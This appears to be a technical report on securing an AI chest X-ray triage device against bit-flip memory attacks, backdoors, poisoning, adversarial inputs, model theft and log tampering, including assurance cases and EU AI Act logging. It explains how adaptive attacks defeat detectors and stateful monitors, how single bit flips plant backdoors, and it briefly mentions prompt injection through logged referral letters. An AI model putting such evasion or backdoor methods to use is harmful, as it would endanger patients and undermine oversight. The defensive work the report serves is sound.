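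Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show this on a separate graphics card, in *GPUHammer*. They searched four sections of memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, at about 30 hours per section, and found eight bits they could flip. They then used four of those bits to attack five standard image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each model and bit, they made 50 attempts, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst damage.

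Two of the four bits fell on the highest exponent bit of a weight. With one of them, the accuracy of the ResNet50 model fell from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other two bits fell among the digits and had almost no effect. The attack depended on several conditions:

- The attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim.
- Error correction was off.
- The memory software immediately reused freed memory, so the attacker could steer the model onto a weak spot.

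The same search found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Hospital staff would probably soon notice if a model lost all its accuracy, but a backdoor is harder to notice. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping a single bit can plant one. These backdoors worked 99.6% of the time on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.06%.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) demonstrated an attack that alters a model's weights after they are loaded, on an Intel computer whose main and graphics processors share memory. The attacking program paused the model's software twice, first to move chosen weights onto weak memory cells, and then to flip the bits after the weights were in place but before the first image. A check at loading would have missed the change because it would have run before the bits were flipped. Triggers worked 88.9% of the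 time on average. The attack relies on strong assumptions, including that the attacker knows the model and can run a program on the same machine that pauses the model's software.

For the X-ray device, replacing an unprotected model file would be far easier than flipping chosen bits in memory, so the developer should put signatures and secure boot in place first. The developer should also give the device its own computer, because the bit-flipping attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same machine.

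### Is error-correcting memory enough?

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that it uses to repair small errors. In 2025 it seemed an adequate defence against bit flips because it corrects single flips, the only kind in the GPUHammer experiment. It slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3–10%.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) made that advice out of date with *GPUThor*. They caused about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte on the A6000, with error correction off, by accessing the most damaging memory rows more often than the others. With so many flips, some fall close together. The researchers inferred that NVIDIA's code protects each block of 16 bytes, corrects one flip in it and detects two. Three flips can look like one, and the code then changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction.

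With error correction on, the attack caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. Such errors also gave the attacker full control of the host computer. Each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and the attack caused about one an hour. It didn't work on the newer GDDR6 GPUs tested, or on GPUs with two other types of memory.

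NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises the advice as keeping error correction on but combining it with memory isolation and error monitoring, because error correction alone is not a complete defence. Error correction is worth having in the X-ray device to protect against ordinary memory faults as well as attacks. But the developer's safety argument should name the exact hardware, and someone should review that argument when a stronger attack appears.

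*SANAI* (2026), a more experimental approach, uses the lowest bits of some weights to store check bits for the rest, so the check bits need no extra memory. They detect any single flip in the protected bits. Storing them this way changes the weights slightly, so the developer would have to test the modified model.

### Checking again during use

Repeated hashing limits how long a corrupted model can run unnoticed. The program has to hash the copy the processor is using, because the file on disk may be intact even when that copy is corrupted. Software often rearranges weights when it loads them, so the developer may need to record a separate reference hash for the loaded form.

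If a hospital takes 50,000 X-rays a year and the device hashes its model hourly, the device could process about six patients' images with a corrupted model before the next check. The hash takes a fraction of a second, so the device could compute it before every image.

A small gap would remain between verification and use. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes this gap for the temporary data that language-model servers keep in memory, where a bit can flip after the main processor has verified a block but before the GPU reads it. The maintainers of vLLM, the server software in question, declined a proposed fix because they did not find the attack plausible in current deployments. The X-ray device could narrow the gap by hashing again after each image and releasing the result only if the second hash matches. This catches lasting changes,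 but not a value that changes and then reverts before the second hash.

Hashing the weights cannot reveal a fault in the code that uses them. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that flips a single bit in the running code and evades defences that examine only the model. A known-answer test can help because it exercises the weights, the code and the processor together. The device analyses stored X-rays and compares its answers with those of the approved version.

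If a fault changes a share *q* of the device's answers, *n* randomly chosen images will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A model that has started giving every image the same answer will fail the test at once if the test set includes both healthy and collapsed lungs. But if a backdoor changes only 0.06% of ordinary answers, 100 images have a 6% chance of revealing it.

Comparing the model's internal scores is more sensitive than comparing flags, because a changed weight usually shifts the scores a little even when the flag stays the same. But some GPU calculations vary slightly from run to run, so the developer has to allow a tolerance, and a very small change could go undetected.

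### The same model, not a good model

All these checks compare the model with an approved version, so passing them proves only that the two match. If the approved version contains a backdoor, its hash will still match, its signature will still be valid and the security chip will correctly report that the device loaded it.

The FDA notes that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data but not its validity. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry group that develops provenance standards, says that signatures help against malicious changes made after signing. They do not protect against earlier changes, such as a backdoor in the public pretrained model.

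Integrity checks are still essential because they connect the test results to the device in the hospital. If testers suppressed 3 of 500 flags on release 5, a matching hash lets the hospital apply that result to its own copy. The developer could make this connection explicit by including the test report in the signed list. The signature would prevent anyone from later attaching the report to a different model, though it would not make the report more accurate.

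### Stolen keys and old versions

Someone who steals the private signing key can produce malicious releases that pass every signature check. The developer can keep the key in a hardware module that creates signatures but never reveals the key, and require two people to approve each signature. An intruder in the developer's network might still get the module to sign the wrong file. Checking releases against a separate list of approved hashes, kept on a server that the signing staff cannot change, would expose any release that had a valid signature but no approval.

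OMS also supports keyless signing, which ties a signature to the signer's online identity instead of a long-lived key. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker can target the account instead. With either method, devices need to be notified when the developer no longer trusts a key or account, and a device without an internet connection may keep accepting its signatures for months.

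In a rollback attack, the attacker installs an old release that the developer signed but has since replaced because of a known weakness. The attacker doesn't need a key because the release already has a valid signature. To prevent this, the FDA recommends signing the version number as well as the software. The device can then record the highest version it has installed, in memory that an intruder cannot reset, and reject anything lower.

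That rule could stop the hospital from returning to last year's model if this year's training data turned out to be poisoned. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. The FDA accepts downgrades that are absolutely necessary for safety and suggests signing new metadata for them. The developer could reissue the model from release 5 as release 7, and the device would accept it as an authorised upgrade.

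### Models that change after testing

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. This changes almost every weight, so the original hash no longer matches. The developer could sign the compressed file in seconds, but the test results would still apply only to the original, and an attack that failed on the original might work on the compressed version. The developer should compress the model first, then test it, then sign it. If the device's software converts the model again for each hospital's processor, the testers should use the converted version.

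Fine-tuning at the hospital raises the same problem, and also the question of who is responsible. ETSI notes that operators who change a system can become its provider under the AI Act, so a hospital that fine-tunes the model might have to show that the model resists attack.

A model that keeps learning during use soon stops matching any fixed hash. The developer can hash the learning software and record each update, but this shows only that the approved process ran, and an attacker can still feed that process poisoned data. It is safer to let a separate copy learn, test that copy at intervals and release it as a new signed version. In the United States, the developer could use a "predetermined change control plan" to agree with FDA in advance on the types of change and the tests.

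### When a check fails during use

If an update fails its check, the device can reject it and keep running the old version. A failed check during use is harder to handle, because stopping the device may injure someone. The FDA advises weighing benefit and risk when deciding whether a security event should affect a device's normal function. Staff cannot do this well in the seconds after an alarm, so the developer has to design the response beforehand.

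The X-ray device can afford to stop, because radiologists still read every image in the ordinary order. But it must tell them that it has stopped. If the flags simply cease, the radiologists may assume that no urgent cases have arrived. The response could have four steps:

1. Hold back new results and alert the radiology department.
2. Load a fresh copy of the model from protected storage and verify it.
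3. Run the known-answer test, and stay off if it fails.
4. Re-analyse every image since the last successful check, because the corrupted model may have missed a collapsed lung.

A car travelling at speed cannot switch off its vision system and wait, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect model, such as simpler software that uses other sensors to stop somewhere safe. An infusion pump might continue at the last dose a clinician confirmed, within fixed limits, while an alarm sounds. In both cases, the designer's choice between a possibly corrupted model and a less capable substitute depends on how much harm each could do before a human takes over.

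If every failed check shuts the device down, an attacker can also easily deny patients its help by deliberately flipping a few bits. Automatic recovery reduces this danger, but a device that restarts every few minutes is of little benefit, so after a set number of failures it should stay off until an engineer has examined it. Many failures will not be malicious, such as those caused by a worn disk, but the device cannot distinguish them from attacks when they occur and should respond to both in the same way.

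Testers can verify the checks and the response together by causing each kind of failure. They could alter one bit in every listed file, add an unlisted file, sign a release with an untrusted key, install an old version and change a weight in memory. For each failure, they should record whether the device detected it, how long that took and what the radiologists saw.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
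|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one with the recorded hash | Whether someone replaced the recorded hash too |
| Signature on a list of hashes | The holder of the key signed these exact files | Stolen keys, unlisted settings, old releases and anything wrong before signing |
| Signed version number with a stored minimum | The release is no older than the device allows | Weaknesses in the current release |
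| Verification at loading | The files matched when the software loaded them | Later changes in memory, or an intruder who disabled the check |
| Secure boot | Only signed software ran at each verified step of start-up | Steps outside the chain, and attacks after start-up |
| Remote attestation | The security chip recorded the approved hashes | Later changes in memory, and flaws in the chip |
| Error-correcting memory | No error that the code can detect occurred in the data read | Groups of flips that the code misses or "repairs" wrongly |
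| Repeated hashing in memory | The weights matched at the moment of the check | Changes between checks, and faults in the running code |
| Known-answer test | The device gave the approved answers on the stored images | Backdoors and other faults that those images do not trigger |

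## What should be logged about attacks, and what can logs show?

An adversarial event is a logged occurrence that may indicate an attack, such as a failed signature check or an unusual series of queries. Logs of these events can help hospital staff notice an attack, find the patients it affected and identify which model was running at the time. The logs are much weaker evidence that no attack took place.

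### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The article does not mention attacks, but Article 15(5) calls for measures to detect them where appropriate, and a provider would struggle to show that its detection works without a record of what it detected.

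Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's page *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers such as hospitals. A hospital that has reason to think the device presents a risk must also suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of these as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of several harms, including death and serious harm to health. A provider does not have to report an attack that caused none of these harms, so other hospitals may never hear of a failed attempt.

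### Two unfinished standards

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, covers logging under Article 12. CEN submitted it for enquiry (a round of comments and voting) in May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Following either logging draft therefore does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

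In its draft, CEN counts changes in security status and in measures of data integrity as events, along with expected changes that do not happen. For the X-ray device, this would include a hash check scheduled for 3 a.m. that did not run, perhaps because an intruder had switched it off. CEN also wants the logs to show that the system matched the version on the market, which is a good reason to put the model's hash in every record.

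One of CEN's definitions treats a threat to an AI system as a hazard only if the threat is itself a source of harm to people's health or fundamental rights. A developer might therefore conclude that it need not log attempts to copy the model. It should still log them, because an attacker can use a copy to prepare manipulated images.

An earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN-CENELEC circulated in November 2025, lists "potential attack" and "adversarial attack" among the triggers for logging and gives a cyberattack as an example of when to log more often. Providers would have to justify their choice of events and specify what the system does when log storage is full. The draft's introduction states that developers cannot fully know what to log until the system is running, so the first list of events will need revision. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association,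 adds that logs must cover error handling, including fallbacks, notices to users and recovery steps.

### A sample record

The ISO/IEC draft describes a log entry as typically combining a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity. An invented entry for the X-ray device might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2028, 02:17:43 UTC |
| Source and event | Device 3; possible manipulated input |
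| Severity | High |
| Model hash | SHA-256 code beginning 9f2c41 (release 5) |
| Input reference | Coded study number, and a hash of the image as the device received it |
| Output | No flag; score 0.31, threshold 0.50 |
| Detector score | 0.97; alert level 0.90 |
| Check result | Model hash correct in memory; no image signature, because the scanner is too old to sign |
| Action taken | Alerted the on-call radiologist; saved a copy of the image |

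The hash of the received image matters because an attacker may have altered the image on its way from the scanner, and the hospital's archive would still hold the original. If the device recorded only the study number, an investigator would find an ordinary X-ray in the archive and no sign of an attack. The device should write a shorter record for every image, including those that raise no alert, because the detector may have missed earlier attacks.

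### Events for each class of threat

The device can record only some of the relevant events, because poisoning and supply-chain compromise mostly leave traces in the developer's systems. The developer therefore has to log what happens during training and updates too. The table gives examples, with innocent explanations that staff would have to rule out.

| Threat class | Events to log | Possible innocent explanation |
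|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Near-duplicate images in a hospital's upload; labels that a second radiologist disputes unusually often; a training file whose hash has changed | A repeated upload, or a new radiologist with different habits |
| Input manipulation | Invalid image signature; detector alert; a missed collapse that a radiologist finds later | A faulty scanner, or an ordinary error by the model |
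| Model inversion | Repeated queries about one person's X-ray; an attempt to read internal scores or the model file | An engineer testing the device |
| Model extraction | An account near its query limit; bulk downloads of stored images and answers | A research project, or a move to a new archive |
| Supply-chain compromise | A failed hash or signature check on a supplier's file; an unexpected connection to the internet | A damaged download, or a badly configured update |

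### Can software detect manipulated inputs?

One type of detector runs the model on an image and on a slightly blurred copy. It raises an alert if the two scores differ a lot, since optimised noise often depends on fine detail that blurring destroys. Other detectors look for unusual patterns in the network's internal calculations, or use a second network trained to recognise altered images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used adaptive attacks to defeat ten detectors of these and similar kinds. They mostly searched for alterations that both made the model wrong and kept the detector's score low. The detectors had relied on traits of particular attacks that are not inherent in adversarial examples.

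Tramèr (2022) later proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* why progress is difficult. Suppose a detector and a model together withstand every alteration up to size *ε*, meaning that the detector rejects the altered image or the model classifies it correctly. The two can then correctly classify any image altered by up to *ε*/2:

1. Search all images within *ε*/2 of the received one for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that distance and the detector accepts it.
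2. Give the accepted image the model's answer. This image is at most *ε* from the original, so the answer must be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is a useful check on published results. Tramèr reviewed 13 detectors, and for 11 of them the reported performance would have implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, so those reports were probably too optimistic.

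An attacker without the model file may need to submit hundreds of slightly different versions of one X-ray to find an alteration that fools the model. To detect this, the device can store a compact fingerprint of each image and raise an alert when many recent fingerprints are nearly the same. It should compare queries across all accounts, because an attacker can use several accounts to avoid detection. Monitoring for attempts to copy the model uses similar methods.

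These detectors have also failed against attackers who adapt. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng et al., 2023) describes attacks that first send queries to learn what a detector tolerates, then keep later queries just different enough to avoid detection. On several datasets, this raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100%.

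Detectors can still catch crude attacks, but the developer should measure the detection rate separately for attackers who know about the detector and those who don't.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 15 hospitals use the device and together send it 2,000 images a day. The detector catches 90% of manipulated images and wrongly raises an alert on 1% of the others. If one image in 100,000 is manipulated, the share of alerts that are real is

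(0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. Staff would see around 20 false alarms a day and one real alert every eight weeks. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take more than three hours a day.

A stricter alert level reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks. The value of an alert also depends on how common attacks are at the time:

| Situation | False alarms | Real alerts | Share that are real |
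|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 20 a day | One every 56 days | 1 in 1,100 |
| Stricter level: 50% detection, 0.01% false alarms | One every 5 days | One every 100 days | 1 in 21 |
| First detector, during a campaign that alters 1 image in 1,000 | 20 a day | About 2 a day | 1 in 12 |

A hospital that already suspects an intruder should therefore take alerts more seriously than usual, and so should one that sees a cluster of them. One hospital's share of the false alarms is between one and two a day, so ten in a day would be extremely unlikely if they occurred independently. The cause might be a faulty scanner and not an attacker, but someone should investigate either way.

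Automatic follow-up checks reduce the work further. When the detector raises an alert, software can fetch the original from the scanner and compare the two images. If they are identical, nobody altered the image in transit. The hospital could also compare every image overnight. Even without a detector, this would reveal any alteration in transit, but it would not reveal a patch placed in front of the scanner.

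### Making tampering visible

An intruder who can alter images may also be able to delete the records of doing so. A hash chain makes this visible. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record and *H* is a hash function, the device stores with each record

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing record 500 changes the correct hash for that record and every later one. An intruder with full control of the device could recompute the whole chain, so the device sends its latest hash to another organisation, such as the developer, every few minutes. Rewriting any record made before the last transmission would then contradict the hash that organisation holds, though the intruder could still rewrite later records. Numbering the records and sending a regular "still running" message helps reveal a log that has been cut short.

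The developer can also arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers two below it. An auditor can then verify one record among 50,000 using 16 other hashes, without seeing anything about the other patients.

A valid chain proves that nobody changed the records after the device sent out the hash, but the records may already have been false when the device wrote them. An intruder who controls the device could make it record "model hash correct" while it runs another model, so important checks should produce evidence that the device cannot forge, such as a signature from its security chip.

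### How long to keep logs and images

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. If an attack or fault could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft requires providers to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and its cause. A late diagnosis of a collapsed lung can cause such harm. Poisoned images may not affect the device until the yearly retraining, so the developer should keep training records for at least as long as any model trained on that data remains in use.

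However, datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary. A log that links a patient to a time and a suspected condition is personal data even without a name.

The hospital could keep the small text records for several years but delete most of the input images after, say, 30 days. It would keep images longer if they triggered alerts. If the chain contains only a hash of each image, deleting the image leaves the chain intact. The hash should include a secret key, because otherwise anyone with a copy of a patient's X-ray could hash it and check whether it appears in the log.

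### Logs as a target

The sample record contains the model's score, which the device does not show to users. A thief who obtained a year of logs and the matching images could use the scores to train a much better copy of the model, and could learn from the detector's scores which alterations it tends to miss. Staff who triage alerts need the scores, but most other log users don't, so the hospital should store them separately under stricter access rules.

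Attackers can also use the log to reach other systems. In December 2021, the Log4Shell vulnerability let attackers take over servers by getting Log4j, a common logging library, to record a specially written line of text. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise its logs, instructions hidden in a logged referral letter could affect the summary. Logging software should treat all outside input as untrusted data.

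An attacker could trigger thousands of events to fill the log's storage or hide the one that matters. The device should reserve space for severe events and raise an alarm before it overwrites any records.

### Following one alert

The alert in the sample record arrives at 02:17. The device immediately prompts the on-call radiologist to read the image, so that the patient doesn't have to wait while engineers find the cause. Software then fetches the original from the scanner. Almost every pixel differs between the two images, by up to 1% of the brightness range, and the model's score for the original is 0.88, well above the threshold for a flag. Compression might explain small pixel differences, but it would rarely change the score that much. By 02:40, an engineer has declared an attack.

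The hospital suspends the device and tells its radiologists that no flags will appear. Staff then compare the logged hash of every recent image with a hash of the scanner's original. They find 11 more altered images from the previous five days, none of which had triggered an alert. One showed a collapsed lung, and the patient had waited six hours longer than they would have with a flag. The detector caught 1 of the 12 altered images, compared with 90% in the developer's tests, perhaps because the attacker knew how it worked.

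The engineer copies the device's memory, disk and logs before repairing anything, because restarting the device could erase the only trace of an intruder's program. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

The logged model hash is correct, but an intruder on the network may also have reached the device's computer, so the engineer wipes it, installs release 5 from protected storage and repeats the integrity checks and known-answer test. This restores the approved model but does not stop the attack, because the same altered images would fool release 5 again. The hospital has to secure the connection to the scanner before turning the device back on, and the developer adds the 12 images to its tests. If the logs had shown evidence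 of poisoned training data, the developer would have had to return to the last model trained before the poisoned batch arrived.

The hospital reports the incident to the developer first. Article 73 normally gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can submit an incomplete report first and finish it later.

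For medical devices, however, the AI Act limits these reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the six-hour wait seriously harmed the patient, the developer would report that under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own deadlines. The hospital may have a tighter deadline, because altering patient data without authorisation can be a data breach under the GDPR. The hospital must report such a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

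### Why an empty log is weak evidence

An empty log would suggest a fault. With 2,000 images a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of a day without any alerts is about 1 in 500 million. More likely, the detector has stopped working or someone has deleted the records.

A log with alerts but no confirmed attacks is harder to interpret. Suppose an attacker altered ten images, and the detector's chance of catching each was independent of the others. If the attack was crude and that chance was 90%, the detector would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing all ten. If the attacker adapted to the detector and reduced its detection rate to 5%, the chance of missing all ten would be about 60%. The log is therefore strong evidence that ten crude attacks didn't happen, but it does almost nothing to rule out ten adaptive ones.

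The developer can check what the log would record during an attack by sending altered test images through the live system, labelled so that they stay out of patients' records. If the developer sends 60 test images and the log records an alert for every one, the detection rate for attacks of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The tests should include images designed to evade the detector.

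Some attacks would leave no trace however well the logging worked. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can run membership tests on their own computer. Clean-label poison can pass every check on the training data. A supplier's backdoor produces no event until someone uses the trigger, and may not produce one even then. A hospital that reports "no attacks detected" should therefore state which kinds of attack its logs could have recorded.

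## How does the evidence fit into an assurance case?

By this point the developer of the X-ray device has test reports, provenance records, hashes, logs and perhaps some proofs. An assessor given only these documents would have to work out what each one supports and whether anything is missing. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that others can check it.

Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after a fire at Windscale. Offshore oil production, the railways and high-rise housing followed, each after fatal accidents. In these industries the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. This approach suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Some documents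 on AI in safety-related products, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, now require such an argument (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, 2026).

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the device resists manipulated inputs". Evidence is what supports the claim, such as a test report, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough. Few important claims follow directly from one document, so the developer splits each claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for every part.

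Many industries draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly introduced at the University of York. Its main elements are:

| Element | Shape | Content | Example for the X-ray device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The device resists manipulated inputs |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a claim splits into smaller ones | Consider each kind of alteration separately |
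| Solution | Circle | Evidence | The test report for release 5 |
| Context | Rounded box | Facts that fix what the claim means | Version 3 of the threat model |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument relies on without proving it | Intruders cannot reach the scanner |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a choice is reasonable | Why the limit is 1% per pixel |

A diamond under a claim means that the argument for it is unfinished. An "away goal" points to a claim that another part of the case supports. The main alternative notation, CAE, uses only claims, arguments and evidence as its basic parts.

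A neatly diagrammed assurance case can still contain a weak argument. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) describes one remedy, a separate confidence argument. For example, if the safety argument includes the claim that testers suppressed only 3 of 500 flags, the confidence argument would contain the reasons for thinking their attacks were strong enough to make that result meaningful.

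### The York method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a machine-learning component's safety case while developing the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with a GSN template that the developer fills in. After a failure at one stage, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

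The last column of the table, which is not part of AMLAS, lists what the developer of the X-ray device would have to add to cover attacks.

| Stage | What AMLAS requires | Addition for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Take the safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis and give the component its share | A threat model |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Attacker budgets |
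| 3. Data | Show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Provenance and poisoning tests |
| 4. Learning | Record and justify the choice of model and training method | Checks on pretrained models and software |
| 5. Verification | Test or formally verify every requirement, independently of the developers | Adaptive attacks |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component within the system and monitor the assumptions | Integrity checks and attack logs |

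The original AMLAS method covers attacks in little depth. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, and their examples are flooded roads and failed sensors. They include a security requirement only if it affects the safety of the output. Most of the requirements for the X-ray device would qualify, but AMLAS gives little guidance on writing them. At the deployment stage, it lists "adversarial behaviours" as one of several causes of erroneous inputs.

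The data stage has a more serious gap. Clean-label poisoned data could pass as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, because the images come from the right hospitals and carry the right labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which developers of a road-sign detector start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. The justification is that the driving scenes are similar, and it does not address whether someone could have tampered with the network. The paper does recommend gathering test data with an "adversarial mindset", but this refers to hard, realistic cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog.

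*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) makes a different criticism, that AMLAS deals mainly with development and does not fully address systems that learn or adapt in use. Paterson and colleagues now put more emphasis on monitoring after release and plan to extend the method to cover a system's whole life. AMLAS is still a sensible starting point for the X-ray device because it ties every test to an injury that the test is supposed to prevent, but a developer could follow all six stages exactly without trying any attacks.

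### A skeleton for the X-ray device

The top claim might be:

> An attacker described in the threat model can suppress at most 4 in 100 of the device's correct flags for collapsed lungs.

The context is release 5, adult chest X-rays, supported scanners and version 3 of the threat model. One assumption is that the hospital keeps intruders away from the scanner. The strategy is to argue separately for each class of threat. Each branch below includes its main defeater, a reason the claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

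| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker who controls 3% of the retraining images, but no labels, cannot suppress more than 2 in 100 flags | Tests on a deliberately poisoned copy of the data; provenance records | Someone could bribe the contractor who labels the images |
| Input manipulation | An attacker with the model file who changes each pixel by up to 1% cannot suppress more than 2 in 100 flags | White-box tests that suppressed 3 of 500 flags | A better attack would have suppressed more |
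| Model extraction | A copy of the model gives an attacker nothing that the white-box testers did not have | The testers' access and methods; results of extraction tests | An attacker can work on a copy for far longer than the testers did |
| Model inversion | Memorised records do not make the device miss more collapsed lungs | Comparison of models trained with and without each patient's earlier X-rays | Too few returning patients had a collapsed lung to show a difference |
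| Supply-chain compromise | Nothing from a supplier contains hidden behaviour that suppresses flags | Verified files; scans that caught 95 of 100 planted backdoors | The publisher used a backdoor that scanners cannot find |

The inversion branch is narrow because most leakage harms privacy rather than health. The developer can argue that patients' privacy is protected in a separate security case and link that case to this one with an away goal.

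A reviewer should next ask whether the five smaller claims together guarantee the top one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, generally expect this of every step in an argument, because otherwise the reasoning has a gap. This skeleton has at least two gaps.

An attacker might combine poisoning with manipulated images. If they use poisoning on some patients and manipulated images on others, the two limits of 2 in 100 add up to 4 in 100, which the top claim allows. But an attacker might also poison the model so that faint noise fools it more easily, and the combination could then suppress more than 4 in 100. Testing each attack separately would not reveal this, so the developer would also have to run the input attacks on a deliberately poisoned model.

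The other gap is in the supply-chain branch. Scans that catch 95 of 100 planted backdoors do not limit the damage from one they miss, which might suppress the flag on every image that carries its trigger. The developer could train a second model without using the supplier's model, and flag an image if either model flags it. Otherwise, the developer has to exclude malicious publishers from the top claim and tell hospitals about the exclusion.

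### Connecting the argument to the running device

All the evidence in the table concerns release 5 as the testers received it. The case therefore also needs the claim that each hospital is running the model they tested. Every branch depends on this claim, which integrity checks support. If one hospital's device fails its hash check, none of the test results apply to that device until someone restores the approved model, though they still apply elsewhere.

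Bloomfield and Rushby count this kind of control among the minimal requirements for trusting any system, because without it nobody knows what the evidence relates to. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable record that makes the connection explicit. Each record contains the property tested, the measure, the result, the conditions, a link to the test log and the model's hash. In Zhao's example, an image classifier has an accuracy of 0.85 under AutoAttack, with a stated limit on how much the attack can alter the image. Release software can check such records against a safety policy and block a model that lacks the required evidence.

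When someone transforms an item, its record should not automatically carry over to the result. Zhao gives the example of a dataset with a yes-or-no record that it contains no personal information. A model trained on that dataset needs a different kind of record, a measurement of its resistance to membership attacks, because training introduces a risk that the model has memorised its data.

Logs provide the second connection. Tests before release are based on an assumed attacker, and logs can show that real attackers are different. Locherer and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the case still holds. For a system that detects people, the indicator might be missed detections in five consecutive video frames. When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause and update the system.

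For the X-ray device, each indicator could test one part of the threat model:

| What the threat model states | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Attackers change each pixel by no more than 1% | An altered image that differs from the scanner's original by more |
| An attacker has one account | Two accounts sending nearly identical images in turn |
| Intruders cannot reach the scanner | An unexplained login to the scanner |
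| No contractor alters labels on purpose | One contractor's errors concentrated on patients with pacemakers |

One such observation is enough to show that the threat model is too narrow. The absence of any is much weaker support for it.

### Why the branches are not independent

Giving each branch a percentage and multiplying them would require evidence that the branches are independent. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) contains a simple example of such evidence. A safety argument for a heating system covers its control function and its monitoring function, and a third claim, supported by a formal proof, states that the two are independent. Nobody could prove the same about the branches for the X-ray device, because success in one kind of attack often helps with another.

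Suppose the developer had tested manipulated inputs only with black-box attacks and was 95% confident that the device resists them. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone has copied the model, in which case the device would have only a 20% chance of resisting. The overall confidence is then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

The doubt is 12.5%, two and a half times the 5% for the input branch alone. If the testers had used the full model, a copy would give an attacker little new information, and the confidence would stay near 95% whether or not the attacker had one. White-box testing therefore makes the input branch much less dependent on the extraction branch.

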